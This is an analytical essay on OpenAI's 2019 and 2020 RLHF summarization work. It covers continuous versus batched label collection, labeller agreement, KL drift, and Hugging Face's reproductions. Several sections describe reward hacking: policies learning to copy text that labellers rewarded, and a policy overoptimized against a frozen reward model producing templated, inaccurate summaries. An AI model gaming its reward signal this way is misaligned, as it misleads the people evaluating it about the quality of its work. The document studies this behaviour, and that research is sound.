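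The most thorough outside check is Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023). Hugging Face ran OpenAI's code on both style tasks, wrote its own version, and got nearly identical learning curves. Some of OpenAI's source data had been lost or corrupted, so Hugging Face substituted similar text. It also used a KL target of 6 nats for both tasks, although OpenAI's paper gives 10 for sentiment. The matching curves show that the fixed-dataset training procedure can be reproduced, but the check did not include collecting labels during training.

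Their tests also show that drift can be sensitive to small details. PyTorch and TensorFlow, two software libraries for training neural networks, differ slightly in how they implement Adam, a standard method for updating a model's weights. The PyTorch version made larger changes early in training, and the effect was stronger in the largest GPT-2 model. On the sentiment task, the run with one random seed reached a KL of 17.5 nats, nearly three times the target, which Hugging Face took as a sign of overoptimization.

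## The 2019 summarization tasks: a gain from fresh comparisons, with caveats

Fresh comparisons made almost no difference in the style tasks, but they seemed to help with summarization. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on 60,000 comparisons collected as it trained and another on 60,000 comparisons of the starting model's outputs. Labellers preferred the first policy's summary for nearly two-thirds of the texts. This is the main evidence from 2019 that fresh comparisons help a language model. It is weaker than the margin makes it look, because similar training runs produced policies of quite different quality and the labellers rewarded copying, which the researchers had not wanted.

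### The tasks and the policies

The TL;DR dataset collects long Reddit posts that end with the user's own short summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The CNN/Daily Mail dataset pairs news articles with human-written summaries. In both tasks, the researchers added "TL;DR:" to the end of the text and let the policy continue from there. That label alone can get a pretrained model to write a rough summary, presumably because summaries often follow it on the web.

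Labellers saw only summaries that had a line break between the 55th and 75th tokens, and only the text up to that break. As in the style tasks, PPO penalized summaries without such a break. The policy therefore had to write roughly 40 to 55 words, even when ten would have been enough to summarize the post.

The instructions asked labellers to choose the summary that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own. They told labellers to mark down information that did not appear in the text and, for news, quotations that did not appear word for word. They did not tell labellers to mark down copying.

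For each dataset, the researchers trained three policies with continuous collection, on 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 labels, and one on a fixed set of 60,000. All four started from the pretrained model and never used the human-written summaries. For comparison, they trained a supervised model to imitate those summaries, and a fifth policy that started from the supervised model and learned from 60,000 labels. Their simplest baseline, lead-3, copied the first three sentences of the text.

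The researchers controlled drift less tightly here than in the style tasks. They fixed the penalty coefficient $\beta$ at 0.1 for news and 0.03 for Reddit posts instead of adjusting it to reach a KL target. At 0.03, the penalty is very weak. In the ideal policy, a one-point advantage in score would multiply an output's relative odds by about 300 trillion, compared with 22,000 at 0.1. Without a KL target, the two 60,000-label policies may have drifted by different amounts. If they did, the labellers' preference partly reflects that difference and not only the freshness of the labels.

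### The scores

The researchers compared policies much as they had in the style tasks, with three labellers voting on each of 1,024 texts, but they showed the labellers only one summary from each policy.

They also computed three kinds of ROUGE score. ROUGE-1 counts words shared with the human-written summary, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both. If the human summary is "plane stuck in China" and the policy writes "plane grounded in China", the two share three of their four words but only one of their three pairs. The table gives the average of the three scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the percentage of texts on which each summarizer beat the policy trained on 60,000 continuous labels.

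| Summarizer | ROUGE, TL;DR | ROUGE, CNN/Daily Mail | Wins against 60,000 continuous, TL;DR | Wins against 60,000 continuous, CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 continuous labels | 11.2 | 28.7 | – | – |
| 60,000 fixed-dataset labels | 11.1 | 25.6 | 36% | 35% |
| 30,000 continuous labels | 11.0 | 27.0 | 60% | 38% |
| 15,000 continuous labels | 10.1 | 29.6 | 21% | 53% |
| Starting model | 10.6 | 20.6 | 4% | 9% |
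| Supervised model | 11.9 | 31.1 | 3% | 20% |
| Supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 12.5 | 31.6 | 20% | 26% |
| First three sentences (lead-3) | 11.8 | 31.6 | 55% | 60% |
| Human-written summaries | – | – | 4% | 16% |

With the number of labels held at 60,000, continuous collection won 64–36 on Reddit posts and 65–35 on news. These margins somewhat overstate the labellers' preferences because each comparison was decided by majority vote. If every labeller had the same chance of about 59% of preferring the continuous policy on every text, that policy would win 64% of the votes.

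ROUGE supports the human result only on news, where the continuous policy scored 3.2 points higher. On Reddit posts the difference was 0.1. But ROUGE is a poor guide to these labellers' preferences. The supervised model had a higher ROUGE score than the 60,000-label continuous policy on both datasets, yet labellers preferred the policy's summaries 97–3 on Reddit posts and 80–20 on news. Böhm and colleagues had also found that people disliked many summaries with good ROUGE scores.

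The paper is inconsistent about the Reddit result. Its introduction puts the labellers' preference for continuous collection at 71%, while its table of human evaluations gives 64%. Ziegler and colleagues released the paper in September 2019, and their January 2020 revision still contains both figures. The 71% may come from an earlier evaluation, or it may be a slip, since 71% is also the share of sentences that the Reddit policy copied from the posts. The 64% is the safer figure because the paper states the number of texts behind it and describes the voting.

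### How much of the gain could be noise

Would the result hold for another 1,024 texts? Almost certainly. The standard error on a 64% win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.64 \times 0.36}{1024}} = 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points, which puts 64% about nine standard errors above an even split. The result on news is just as secure in this respect.

It is much less certain that the result would hold for another pair of training runs. Each condition seems to have been tested with only one policy, and a policy's quality depends on chance in training as well as on its labels. Evaluating the same two policies on a million texts would nearly eliminate sampling error, but it would not show whether retraining them would reverse their order.

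The other rows of the table give some idea of how large these chance differences were. On Reddit posts, the policy trained on 30,000 continuous labels beat the one trained on 60,000 by 60–40. Twice as many labels should not make a policy worse, so the likely causes are randomness in training and differences in labelling quality between runs. The result in favor of fresh comparisons on the same dataset was 64–36, which is not a much larger margin.

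News produced a similar reversal. The policy trained on 15,000 labels narrowly beat the one trained on 60,000, by 53–47, and the 60,000-label policy beat the 30,000-label one by 62–38. The researchers did not compare the two smaller runs directly, but the odds can be estimated by multiplication, on the same logistic assumption that underlies the 2020 reward model:

$$\frac{53}{47} \times \frac{62}{38} \approx 1.84$$

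At these odds, the policy trained on 15,000 labels would have beaten the one trained on 30,000 about 65% of the time, the same rate at which continuous collection beat a fixed dataset. The three policies fall in the same order by ROUGE, scoring 29.6 with 15,000 labels, 28.7 with 60,000 and 27.0 with 30,000. Since two quite different measures give the same order, the policies probably did differ in quality, but the number of labels doesn't explain the order.

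In a footnote about the 3-point ROUGE gap on news, Ziegler and colleagues wrote that training runs varied considerably, that repeating them with human labellers was expensive, and that the gap might be "largely noise". The human evaluations compared the same policies, so the same caveat applies to them. The announcement on OpenAI's website said that the summarization tasks needed continuous collection and that the fixed-dataset strategy "performed poorly", but it didn't include this caveat.

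Repeating a continuous run also costs more than repeating a fixed-dataset run. In a continuous run, labellers judge the outputs of that particular policy as it changes, so a repeat with a new random seed needs new labels. A fixed dataset can be reused, so the researchers could have trained several policies on the same 60,000 labels, paying only for computing, and scored them with ROUGE for almost nothing more. That would have shown how much the fixed-dataset result varied between runs and whether the continuous policy fell outside that range.

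The results are also too noisy to estimate how many old labels a fresh one is worth. On news, the policy trained on 15,000 continuous labels scored four ROUGE points above the one trained on 60,000 fixed-dataset labels, and multiplying the odds gives it a win rate of about 68%. On Reddit posts, the fixed-dataset policy scored one ROUGE point higher and had about the same estimated win rate in its favor. The first result suggests that fresh labels are at least four times as valuable, and the second suggests that having four times as many labels matters more than having fresh ones. Neither conclusion is reliable, because the continuous runs behaved erratically as their label counts rose.

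Labellers preferred the continuous policy on both datasets, as the Atari experiments had led the researchers to expect. This agreement is some evidence that fresh comparisons help. But if they had no effect and each pair of runs were a coin toss, both datasets would still favor continuous collection a quarter of the time. A real benefit is therefore more likely than not, but the evidence gives little indication of its size.

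### What the labellers preferred

The policies trained on 60,000 continuous labels mostly copied whole sentences from the source text. Copied sentences made up 71% of their summaries' sentences on Reddit posts and 98% on news, compared with 4% and 8% for the starting model. Nothing in the network's design favored copying, so the policies must have learned it from the comparisons.

Ziegler and colleagues called these policies "smart copiers" because they varied what they copied. On news, 78% of the policy's summaries began with the article's first three words. That fell to 1.4% for articles that opened with a label such as "Winner:", which adds nothing to a summary. On Reddit posts, the share fell from 28% to 0.2% when the post began with "hi", "okay" or a similar word. But the starting model rarely copied such openings either, so the researchers could not tell whether the reward model had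 learned to avoid them or had only learned to reward copying.

A Reddit post about the musician Emma Blackery shows the result. The writer first mentions that the text was going to be a YouTube comment, then explains that her music moves him deeply, that he can't listen to it for long because it overwhelms him, and that he envies her talent. The policy skipped the YouTube remark and copied the next four sentences almost word for word, so its summary included his years as a musician and his love of her songs, but not his envy or distress. The supervised model wrote one sentence in its own words, saying that he is jealous of her music and has "no clue why". This wrongly combined two separate statements in the post, that he envies her talent and that he can't explain why her music moves him.

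Such errors were common in the summaries that paraphrased. At least two of the paper's authors checked 30 summaries from each of four models on each dataset and counted a summary as accurate if the text supported everything in it. The table lists their counts alongside the copying rates, which OpenAI reported as novelty scores in its announcement.

| Summarizer | Sentences copied, TL;DR | Sentences copied, CNN/Daily Mail | Accurate, TL;DR | Accurate, CNN/Daily Mail |
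|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| 60,000 continuous labels | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised model | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised model, then 60,000 labels | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Human-written summaries | 1% | 3% | Not checked | Not checked |

Thirty summaries is a small sample, so the 26 accurate ones on Reddit posts are compatible with a true accuracy rate anywhere from about 70% to 95%. The gap between the copying policy and the others on that dataset is still far too large to be due to chance.

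Summaries copied from the source could still be inaccurate. In one Reddit post, the writer argues that nobody yet knows what went wrong with some voting machines, and gives an invented example in which a machine shows 120 votes while officials report 100. The policy copied the example but left out the "E.g." that introduces it, so the summary presents an imaginary case as fact, even though every complete sentence in it appears in the post.

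The paper gives two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The starting model sometimes copied, labellers chose those summaries because they were accurate, and training made copying more common. On this account, the labellers did what the researchers had asked, and copying was a legitimate, if dull, solution.

The second explanation is that the labellers wanted to work fast, and checking whether a sentence appears in the text takes much less time than judging whether a paraphrase is fair. OpenAI summed up the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it."

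The human-written summaries help distinguish between these explanations. Their writers almost never copied, and the researchers found the summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The copying policy still beat them 96–4 on Reddit posts and 84–16 on news, though they should have done well if labellers had been choosing for accuracy and coverage. Lead-3 beat the human-written summaries by even more, 97–3 and 89–11, and also beat the policy trained on 60,000 human comparisons. The researchers published human evaluations of eight pairs of summarizers with known copying rates, on two datasets each, and the summarizer that copied more won in all 16 cases.

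This doesn't prove that every labeller used the shortcut. Some human-written summaries on Reddit were jokes. The one for the post about Emma Blackery reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a labeller who preferred four copied sentences to that had good reason to. Length may also have affected the choices, because the policies had to write at least 55 tokens and Reddit users did not. But the labellers also rejected most of the human-written summaries of news articles, which are rarely jokes.

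### What fresh comparisons may have taught

The accuracy check suggests one way continuous collection might have made a difference. Only about a fifth of the starting model's summaries were accurate. If the four summaries in a comparison were independent, about 41% of the comparisons in the fixed dataset ($0.8^4$) would have included no accurate summary, and the labeller would have had to choose the least bad one. Wholly copied summaries would have been even rarer than accurate ones. A reward model trained on such choices could learn that text resembling the source is good, but it would get little practice in telling an exact copy from a near copy with the wrong name. In a continuous run, more and more of the comparisons would be between summaries that were mostly copied and mostly true, and the reward model could learn finer distinctions.

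This explanation fits a remark in the paper's introduction. Ziegler and colleagues read the Reddit summaries themselves and reported that those from the fixed-dataset policy were often inaccurate. If that is right, fresh comparisons brought a real improvement, because a summary that misstates its source is bad by any standard. But they gave no figure for how often this happened. Their accuracy check covered the starting model, the supervised model and two policies trained on comparisons, but not the fixed-dataset policy, which is also missing from their table of copied sentences. Neither therefore includes the most useful comparison for this question, between the fixed-dataset policy and one trained with fresh comparisons and the same number of labels.

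Without it, there are at least two possible explanations for the labellers' preference for the continuous policy. That policy may have been more truthful, or it may have copied more and benefited from the shortcut, or both. The evaluation can't distinguish between these explanations because it used the same instructions as the training data and took the labellers' choices as the standard of quality. It measures how well each policy had learned to satisfy these labellers, and fresh comparisons probably did improve that. But the labellers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to a human-written summary, so matching their judgements more closely doesn't necessarily make a summary better.

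## From continuous labelling to batches: the four rounds of 2020

Ziegler and colleagues noticed the 2019 labellers' preference for copied sentences too late to penalize it, and they blamed continuous collection for making the labels harder to check. By the end of the project, they believed that data quality had limited their results more than anything else, and they still thought the best summaries needed fresh comparisons. For the next project, they planned to keep asking people to compare the trained policy's outputs, but not while the policy was training.

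### What made continuous collection hard to run

In a continuous run, labelling, reward model training and policy training all depended on each other, so a bug in one broke them all. Debugging was slow because the researchers couldn't easily change one part and watch the effect. They often had to switch briefly to a fixed dataset, for example by training a reward model on its own, then return to continuous collection until the next fault appeared.

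Label quality was a more lasting problem. Scale AI had to rework its quality checks to fit a turnaround of about 30 minutes. Quality was still hard to maintain over a long run, and the researchers often learned of a decline only after training had finished. Scale assessed its workers while they worked, so by the time it identified a poor labeller, a reward model might already have been trained on some of that person's choices. The researchers could have left those labels out of the next reward model, since each one started afresh, but the policy would already have trained on the earlier model's flawed scores.

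Honest labellers also disagreed so often that careless ones were hard to spot. Suppose an honest labeller picks the same output as a colleague 45% of the time, and someone clicking at random does so 25% of the time. Over 20 queries, the honest labeller matches about nine times and the random one about five, but chance moves each count by about two. Telling them apart reliably takes more than 20 queries, and a continuous run uses the doubtful labels in the meantime.

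Quality control also cost money, because labellers answered test questions that the experiments never used and Scale threw away the work of people who did badly. For short runs, this extra labelling could easily exceed the labelling that the experiment needed, but for longer runs it was modest.

### Test questions that labellers could recognize

Scale checked its freelancers mainly by giving them questions with known answers. To create these, a few trusted labellers judged a large set of the starting model's outputs, and Scale kept the queries on which several of them agreed. It hid these among the real queries, used the answers to estimate each freelancer's reliability, and dropped those who did badly.

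Testing freelancers this way works only if they can't tell a test from a real query. At the start of training they couldn't, because the starting model had written the outputs in both. As training changed the policy, its outputs began to differ from those in the tests, which still came from the starting model. Late in a summarization run, when the policy mostly copied sentences from the post, four copied summaries meant a real query and four loose paraphrases probably meant a test. The validation queries, which mixed outputs from both models, would have blurred the difference a little. A freelancer who noticed could label the paraphrases carefully and rush through the rest. Ziegler and colleagues reported that the tests became distinguishable during training, but not that anyone took advantage of it.

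The tests also became less informative about honest freelancers. A freelancer who can find the one accurate paraphrase among four may still be bad at choosing between four copied passages that are all accurate but leave out different things. The policy's drift undermined the quality checks and the reward model in the same way, since both relied on judgements of text that the policy no longer wrote. Keeping the tests up to date would have required trusted labellers to judge new outputs throughout the run.

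Fixed-dataset collection avoided this problem because every query showed the starting model's outputs. The 2019 summarization experiment may therefore have compared fresh labels that Scale could not check well with old labels that it could, in which case it may have understated the benefit of freshness itself. The published figures can't settle this, because the researchers assessed label quality only on the starting model's outputs. They took a sample of 100 queries that five labellers had each answered, and two of the authors answered them as well. The paper's appendix gives these rates of agreement on the best of four outputs:

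| Who is compared | Sentiment | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two labellers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeller | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

The main text of the same paper gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between authors and labellers, but the appendix gives these figures as the agreement between two labellers. The appendix is probably right, since it lists every pairing with a margin of error, and the figures in the main text seem to come from the wrong row.

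If labellers applied the same standard as the authors but less carefully, an author and a labeller should agree more often than two labellers and less often than two authors. The sentiment figures follow this pattern. On Reddit summaries, however, labellers agreed with each other more often than with the authors, which suggests that they shared a standard the authors did not hold. A common preference for copied text would have this effect. But the gap is only eight points and, given the margins of error, could be due to chance.

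### The proposal to label in batches

Ziegler and colleagues called batched collection "the right middle ground" between continuous and fixed-dataset collection. Labellers could take far longer over each batch, leaving time to check their work before any model trained on it. If something went wrong, the researchers could work on the reward model alone. They would still retrain it from scratch on all the labels each time, but this takes little compute because human labels are too expensive to collect in large numbers.

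Ziegler and colleagues also pointed out that batches would allow *active learning*, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. The human labels train the reward model by ordinary supervised learning, so any active-learning method for supervised models would work, with the policy supplying the unlabelled examples.

One such method picks the examples about which the model is least certain. If a reward model gives two summaries equal chances of being preferred, the entropy of its prediction is 0.69 nats. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the entropy is 0.06, so the model is likely to learn more from a label on the first pair. Another method trains a classifier to tell labelled examples from unlabelled ones, and sends people the examples least like those already labelled. This suits RLHF because a drifting policy produces text unlike the labelled examples. However, Stiennon and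 colleagues described no active-learning method in their account of the 2020 project. They adopted the batches but chose the outputs for each one by judgement.

### Training and checking the labellers

The 2020 project changed how OpenAI worked with labellers as well as when they worked. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the number of summaries they judged, which removed one incentive to take shortcuts. New labellers did paid training on a shared set of summaries. After some comparisons, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labellers could ask questions in a shared chat room and discuss disagreements with the researchers in video calls.

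The instructions were also more detailed than in 2019. They listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, and the first three were capturing the essence of the post, clarity and accuracy. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss.

For example, in one comparison from the dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released, the writer of the post has been in a car accident in the Netherlands and wants an investigation into the other driver's speed. A policy trained with PPO summarized this as "car accident caused me 2-3m damage to my car", although in the post the car had slid two or three metres. The labeller wrote of this summary, "Was the accident caused by driving fast." The labeller also found the writer's own summary unclear, but preferred it with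 a confidence of 8 on the nine-point scale.

These methods seem to have worked. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points). Across the whole training set, agreement between labellers and researchers averaged about 73%. Stiennon and colleagues found lower agreement on pairs of outputs from trained policies.

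The figures from the two projects are not directly comparable, because chance agreement is 25% with four options and 50% with two. A rough correction is to ask how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement each pair of judges covered:

$$\frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

For Reddit summaries in 2019, this gives 0.17 for an author and a labeller and 0.48 for two authors. In 2020 it gives 0.54 for a researcher and a labeller and 0.46 for two researchers. By this measure, the researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, but labellers agreed with researchers much more. The 2020 figures are somewhat inflated because they leave out pairs on which either judge was indifferent, but this is unlikely to explain an increase from 0.17 to 0.54.

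Pay, instructions, the amount of contact with researchers and the number of options also seem to have contributed to the improvement, or could have, so it can't be credited to batches alone. Batches did make supervision easier, because researchers could discuss a labeller's mistakes before the next reward model was due.

The majority choice of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected only one label per pair so they could cover more pairs. They also tried removing low-confidence labels and labels from labellers who agreed less often with the researchers. Neither helped, and filtering generally made the reward model less accurate.

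Labellers' standards may also change over a long project. To check for this, the researchers included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches, and tracked how often labellers preferred each kind. The policy's training did not affect either kind, so a change in this rate would have suggested that the labellers had changed. The rate stayed roughly constant. The check was limited because the researchers replaced the supervised model several times, and because labellers' standards could have changed for a trained policy's summaries but not for these. It also used part of these batches on outputs that were not fresh.

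### A frozen reward model and a restarted policy

The researchers started each reward model from a supervised summarizer with a new final layer and trained it for one pass through all the labels collected so far. Because no running process needed the model immediately, they could train it with 3 to 10 random seeds and keep the version that did best on held-out comparisons. They also tried at least seven learning rates. The continuous system of 2019 had refitted its reward model 19 times during a run, which left little opportunity for such comparisons.

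The researchers trained every PPO policy in the project against a frozen reward model, starting from a supervised summarizer rather than a policy from an earlier round. They used the earlier policies only to generate text for people to compare.

Restarting discards any bad behaviour that the earlier policy learned by exploiting its reward model. It also keeps the old comparisons useful. The policy writes like a supervised summarizer at the beginning of each run, so the reward model still needs to score that kind of text accurately. Comparisons of earlier PPO policies' outputs become more relevant later in the run. The disadvantage is that each new policy repeats the whole of PPO training, which took about 320 GPU-days for the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

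Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they had no systematic plan for which policies to sample and "chose what seemed best at the time". They also improved the training settings and cleaned the data between rounds, so a later reward model could be better than an earlier one for reasons unrelated to its new labels. They thought a simpler, more systematic approach would probably give the same results.

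### What each round added

The paper's appendix lists how many comparisons each reward model trained on and which models wrote the summaries. The table below adds up those rows, using the paper's names for the reward models, rm1 to rm4. The researchers trained rm3 and rm4 at two sizes on the same labels.

| Reward model | Parameters | New labels | Total labels | Reward-optimized outputs that first appeared in this round |
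|---|---|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 1.3 billion | 10,790 | 10,790 | None |
| rm2 | 6.7 billion | 31,124 | 41,914 | Best-of-8, chosen by rm1 |
| rm3 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 5,231 | 47,145 | Best-of-8 and best-of-63, chosen by rm2; one PPO policy trained against rm1 |
| rm4 | 1.3 and 6.7 billion | 17,564 | 64,709 | Best-of-8 to best-of-512, chosen by rm3; three PPO policies trained against rm3 |

The total is 123 (0.2%) short of the 64,832 comparisons the paper reports. The released files divide the training comparisons into eight numbered batches, so the researchers evidently did not train a new reward model after every batch.

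Almost half of all the labels arrived in the second round, before anyone had compared the output of a PPO policy. The third round added only about 5,200 labels. Its one PPO policy was already out of date, because the researchers had trained it against rm1, and rm2 existed by the time labellers first compared its summaries. The paper lists no PPO policy trained against rm2, so the second round led only to best-of-N policies.

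The next table shows how much of each reward model's training data involved summaries produced with the help of a reward model. The PPO column covers comparisons in which at least one of the two summaries came from a PPO policy. The best-of-N column covers the remaining comparisons with at least one best-of-N summary.

| Reward model | Neither summary reward-optimized | Best-of-N, no PPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
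| rm1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| rm2 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| rm3 | 80.9% | 13.5% | 5.5% |
| rm4 | 62.8% | 14.5% | 22.7% |

Even rm4, the final reward model, was trained mostly on comparisons in which neither summary had been optimized for reward. Comparisons involving only human-written summaries and summaries from the first two supervised models supplied 54% of its labels. The final policies started from a later supervised model, so most of the old labels did not cover summaries from that exact starting point either.

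PPO policies supplied at least one summary in 50% of the comparisons added in the third round and 69% of those added in the fourth. The project therefore moved strongly toward fresh comparisons, but only after it had collected most of the data, and it kept all its old labels.

### What "comparisons on the current policy" leaves out

Only a minority of the 2020 project's data fits the usual short description of batched collection, in which people compare the current policy's outputs and the reward model is then retrained. If "current" means the PPO policies trained against the latest reward model at the time, the description covers the 12,081 comparisons that involve the three rm3 policies, or 19% of the final training set. By contrast, a continuous run with 60,000 labels, 10,000 of them collected in advance, would gather 83% of its labels during training.

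The description also leaves out what the PPO summaries were compared with. In 59% of the PPO comparisons, both summaries came from the same policy. Such pairs teach the reward model to rank that policy's summaries against each other, but they can't reveal a fault that all of them share. If every summary from a policy omits the post's main question, one of them still wins each comparison, and the reward model learns nothing about the omission. A comparison with a human-written summary or another model's output can expose it. Most of the 2019 queries had the same weakness, because all four outputs came from one policy. In 2020, the other 41% of the PPO comparisons, about 6,000, paired the policy's summary with one from another source, sometimes a human.

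The reward models also did not learn from the project's best-known policies. The researchers trained these final policies against rm4, at 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and labellers judged their summaries only to evaluate them. The gap is larger for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, because every PPO policy and every best-of-N model that contributed to the training data had 1.3 billion parameters. The larger reward model had therefore never trained on a reward-optimized summary written by a model as large as the policy it was scoring. Labellers preferred that policy's summaries to human-written ones, a success that depended on what the reward model had learned from smaller models' outputs.

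Hugging Face's later reproduction of the 2020 project took this kind of transfer further. It trained each reward model in one pass over OpenAI's pooled comparisons, then trained new policies with PPO. It used a different family of language models, Pythia, and collected no human comparisons of their outputs. Its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter policy, with GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of people. Hugging Face could therefore use the pooled labels to train policies whose outputs nobody had compared, without repeating the rounds. But the pool already included comparisons of outputs from OpenAI's PPO policies. Hugging Face did not train a reward model without those comparisons, so the reproduction doesn't show how much they contributed.

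## What the 2020 project measured as its policies drifted

The 2020 project's drift figures give some idea of how much its comparisons of PPO summaries contributed. The 2020 paper's appendix lists a KL divergence for every PPO and best-of-N policy, so a reader can compare the labeled text each reward model was trained on with the text it later had to score. The table gives drift in nats, measured from the supervised model each policy started from.

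| Reward model | Optimized outputs in its training data | PPO policies trained against it |
|---|---|---|
| rm1 | None | 1.8 |
| rm2 | Best-of-8: 1.2 | None |
| rm3 | Best-of-8 and best-of-63: 1.2 and 3.2; PPO: 1.8 | 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 |
| rm4 | Best-of-N: 1.2 to 5.2; PPO: 1.8, 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 | 18.0 (1.3 billion parameters) and 14.0 (6.7 billion) |

The mismatch was largest for rm3. The only PPO policy in its training data had drifted 1.8 nats, but the researchers then weakened the penalty and trained three policies against rm3 that drifted much further. Penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave drifts of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the coefficient increased the drift fivefold.

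Labellers then judged these policies' summaries, mostly by comparing two summaries from the same policy. The training data for rm4 gained 372 such comparisons at 3.8 nats, 4,256 at 9.4 and 4,037 at 19.0. The researchers trained the final 1.3-billion-parameter policy against rm4, again with a coefficient of 0.05. It ended 18.0 nats from the same starting model, just short of the farthest policy whose summaries labellers had compared. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy ended 14.0 nats from its own, larger starting model.

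These distances are much greater in total than the 10 nats of the 2019 sentiment policies, but the summaries were also longer. They could run to 48 tokens, and OpenAI found that its policies converged on the longest length allowed. At that length, 18 nats is a little under 0.4 nats per token, about the same as in the sentiment task.

By learning from the labellers' choices, rm4 should have come to mark down some of what they disliked in the earlier policies' summaries, and PPO would then have pushed the final policy in a somewhat different direction. Labels at 19 nats therefore don't guarantee accurate scores at 18. Still, rm4's scores seem to have been accurate enough. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred the smaller final policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. They preferred the larger policy's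 summaries 70% of the time, or 65% after an adjustment for length. A reward model whose scores had become unreliable at 14 or 18 nats could hardly have trained policies this good. These results don't show whether rm4 needed the fresh comparisons to train them.

### Nats from PPO and nats from best-of-N

The table mixes two optimization methods, and their distances in nats are not directly comparable. The 2020 researchers noticed that when a PPO policy and a best-of-N policy had the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries similar in quality, but the PPO policy was farther from the starting model.

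Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this difference with a simulated labeller in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" preferences, and smaller reward models learned from its choices. This let the researchers check the true quality of any policy without paying people. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement, and to do the same damage once optimization had gone too far. Reinforcement learning repeatedly changes the model itself, and some changes increase its drift without affecting the reward. The researchers concluded that KL is a good measure of optimization within one method but should not be used to compare two.

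The best-of-63 summaries in rm3's data, at 3.2 nats, may therefore represent more optimization than the PPO policy at 3.8. In that respect, rm3 was better prepared than the table suggests. But for text that the starting model would almost never produce, it is fairer to compare PPO policies, where the gap is between 1.8 and 19.0 nats.

### Training too hard against rm3

The project tested how far PPO can optimize a policy against a reward model that receives no new labels. The researchers froze rm3, trained PPO policies against it with different penalty coefficients, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. They plotted how often labellers preferred the policy's summaries alongside how often rm3 predicted they would.

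Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, labellers' preference for them fell increasingly short of the reward model's prediction, then declined, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred. The paper plots this curve but does not state how far the policy had drifted at the peak. According to OpenAI's account, the best summaries, those at the peak, had roughly the same predicted reward as human-written summaries at the 99th percentile. Beyond that point, PPO was optimizing for scores that very few human-written summaries reach, so rm3 had few good examples of what a summary with such a score should look like.

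The most extreme policy drifted 250 nats. If its summaries used all 48 tokens, the drift was 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times as probable under the policy as under the starting model. The paper's appendix prints eight of its summaries, including the one about the gymnast that OpenAI also put on its website. Their topics include a broken fridge, a secretive girlfriend and a roommate's rent, but they all follow much the same template. They describe somebody doing something "stubbornly", "insistently" or "obsessively", despite an attempted compromise or another good reason not to, and "negatively effecting" some kind of progress or stability "thoghtwise". They usually end with a plea for help.

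The policy's summaries stayed on topic, and Stiennon and colleagues thought they still reflected the rough gist of the posts, but the details were less accurate. In one human-written summary, a girlfriend covers her own tracks on social networks, while in the policy's version she is "obsessively snooping through personal stuff".

The template may exaggerate features that were reasonable for rm3 to reward. About two-thirds of the posts in the dataset came from forums about relationships or relationship advice, where a good summary often does describe a conflict and ask what to do. A test of the project's reward models also suggests this. The researchers took human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, which normally don't call for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher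 66% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model did so 25% of the time. The larger model did worse on a different test, scoring a post's title written twice above the title written once in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model.

If these were the final reward models, as seems likely, the smaller one still favored requests for advice after the fourth round. That would not be surprising, since most of the fresh comparisons were between two summaries from the same policy and could not reveal a habit that both shared.

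The rm3 experiment shows that a frozen reward model with about 47,000 labels has a limit, even when those labels include some optimized text. It doesn't measure how much further fresh labels would move that limit. The researchers did not report the same curve for rm4, and rm4's training data stopped at the 19-nat policy, so it included no comparisons of the 250-nat summaries. An rm4 policy trained with almost no penalty might have produced a different kind of nonsense at a similar distance.

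### How the decline depends on the labels

Stiennon and colleagues had to pay people for every point on their curve. With simulated labels, Gao and colleagues could measure many such curves and fit formulas to them. They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence and set the starting model's true score to zero. With $a$ and $b$ for the fitted constants, which differ between the two methods, the true scores followed

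$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

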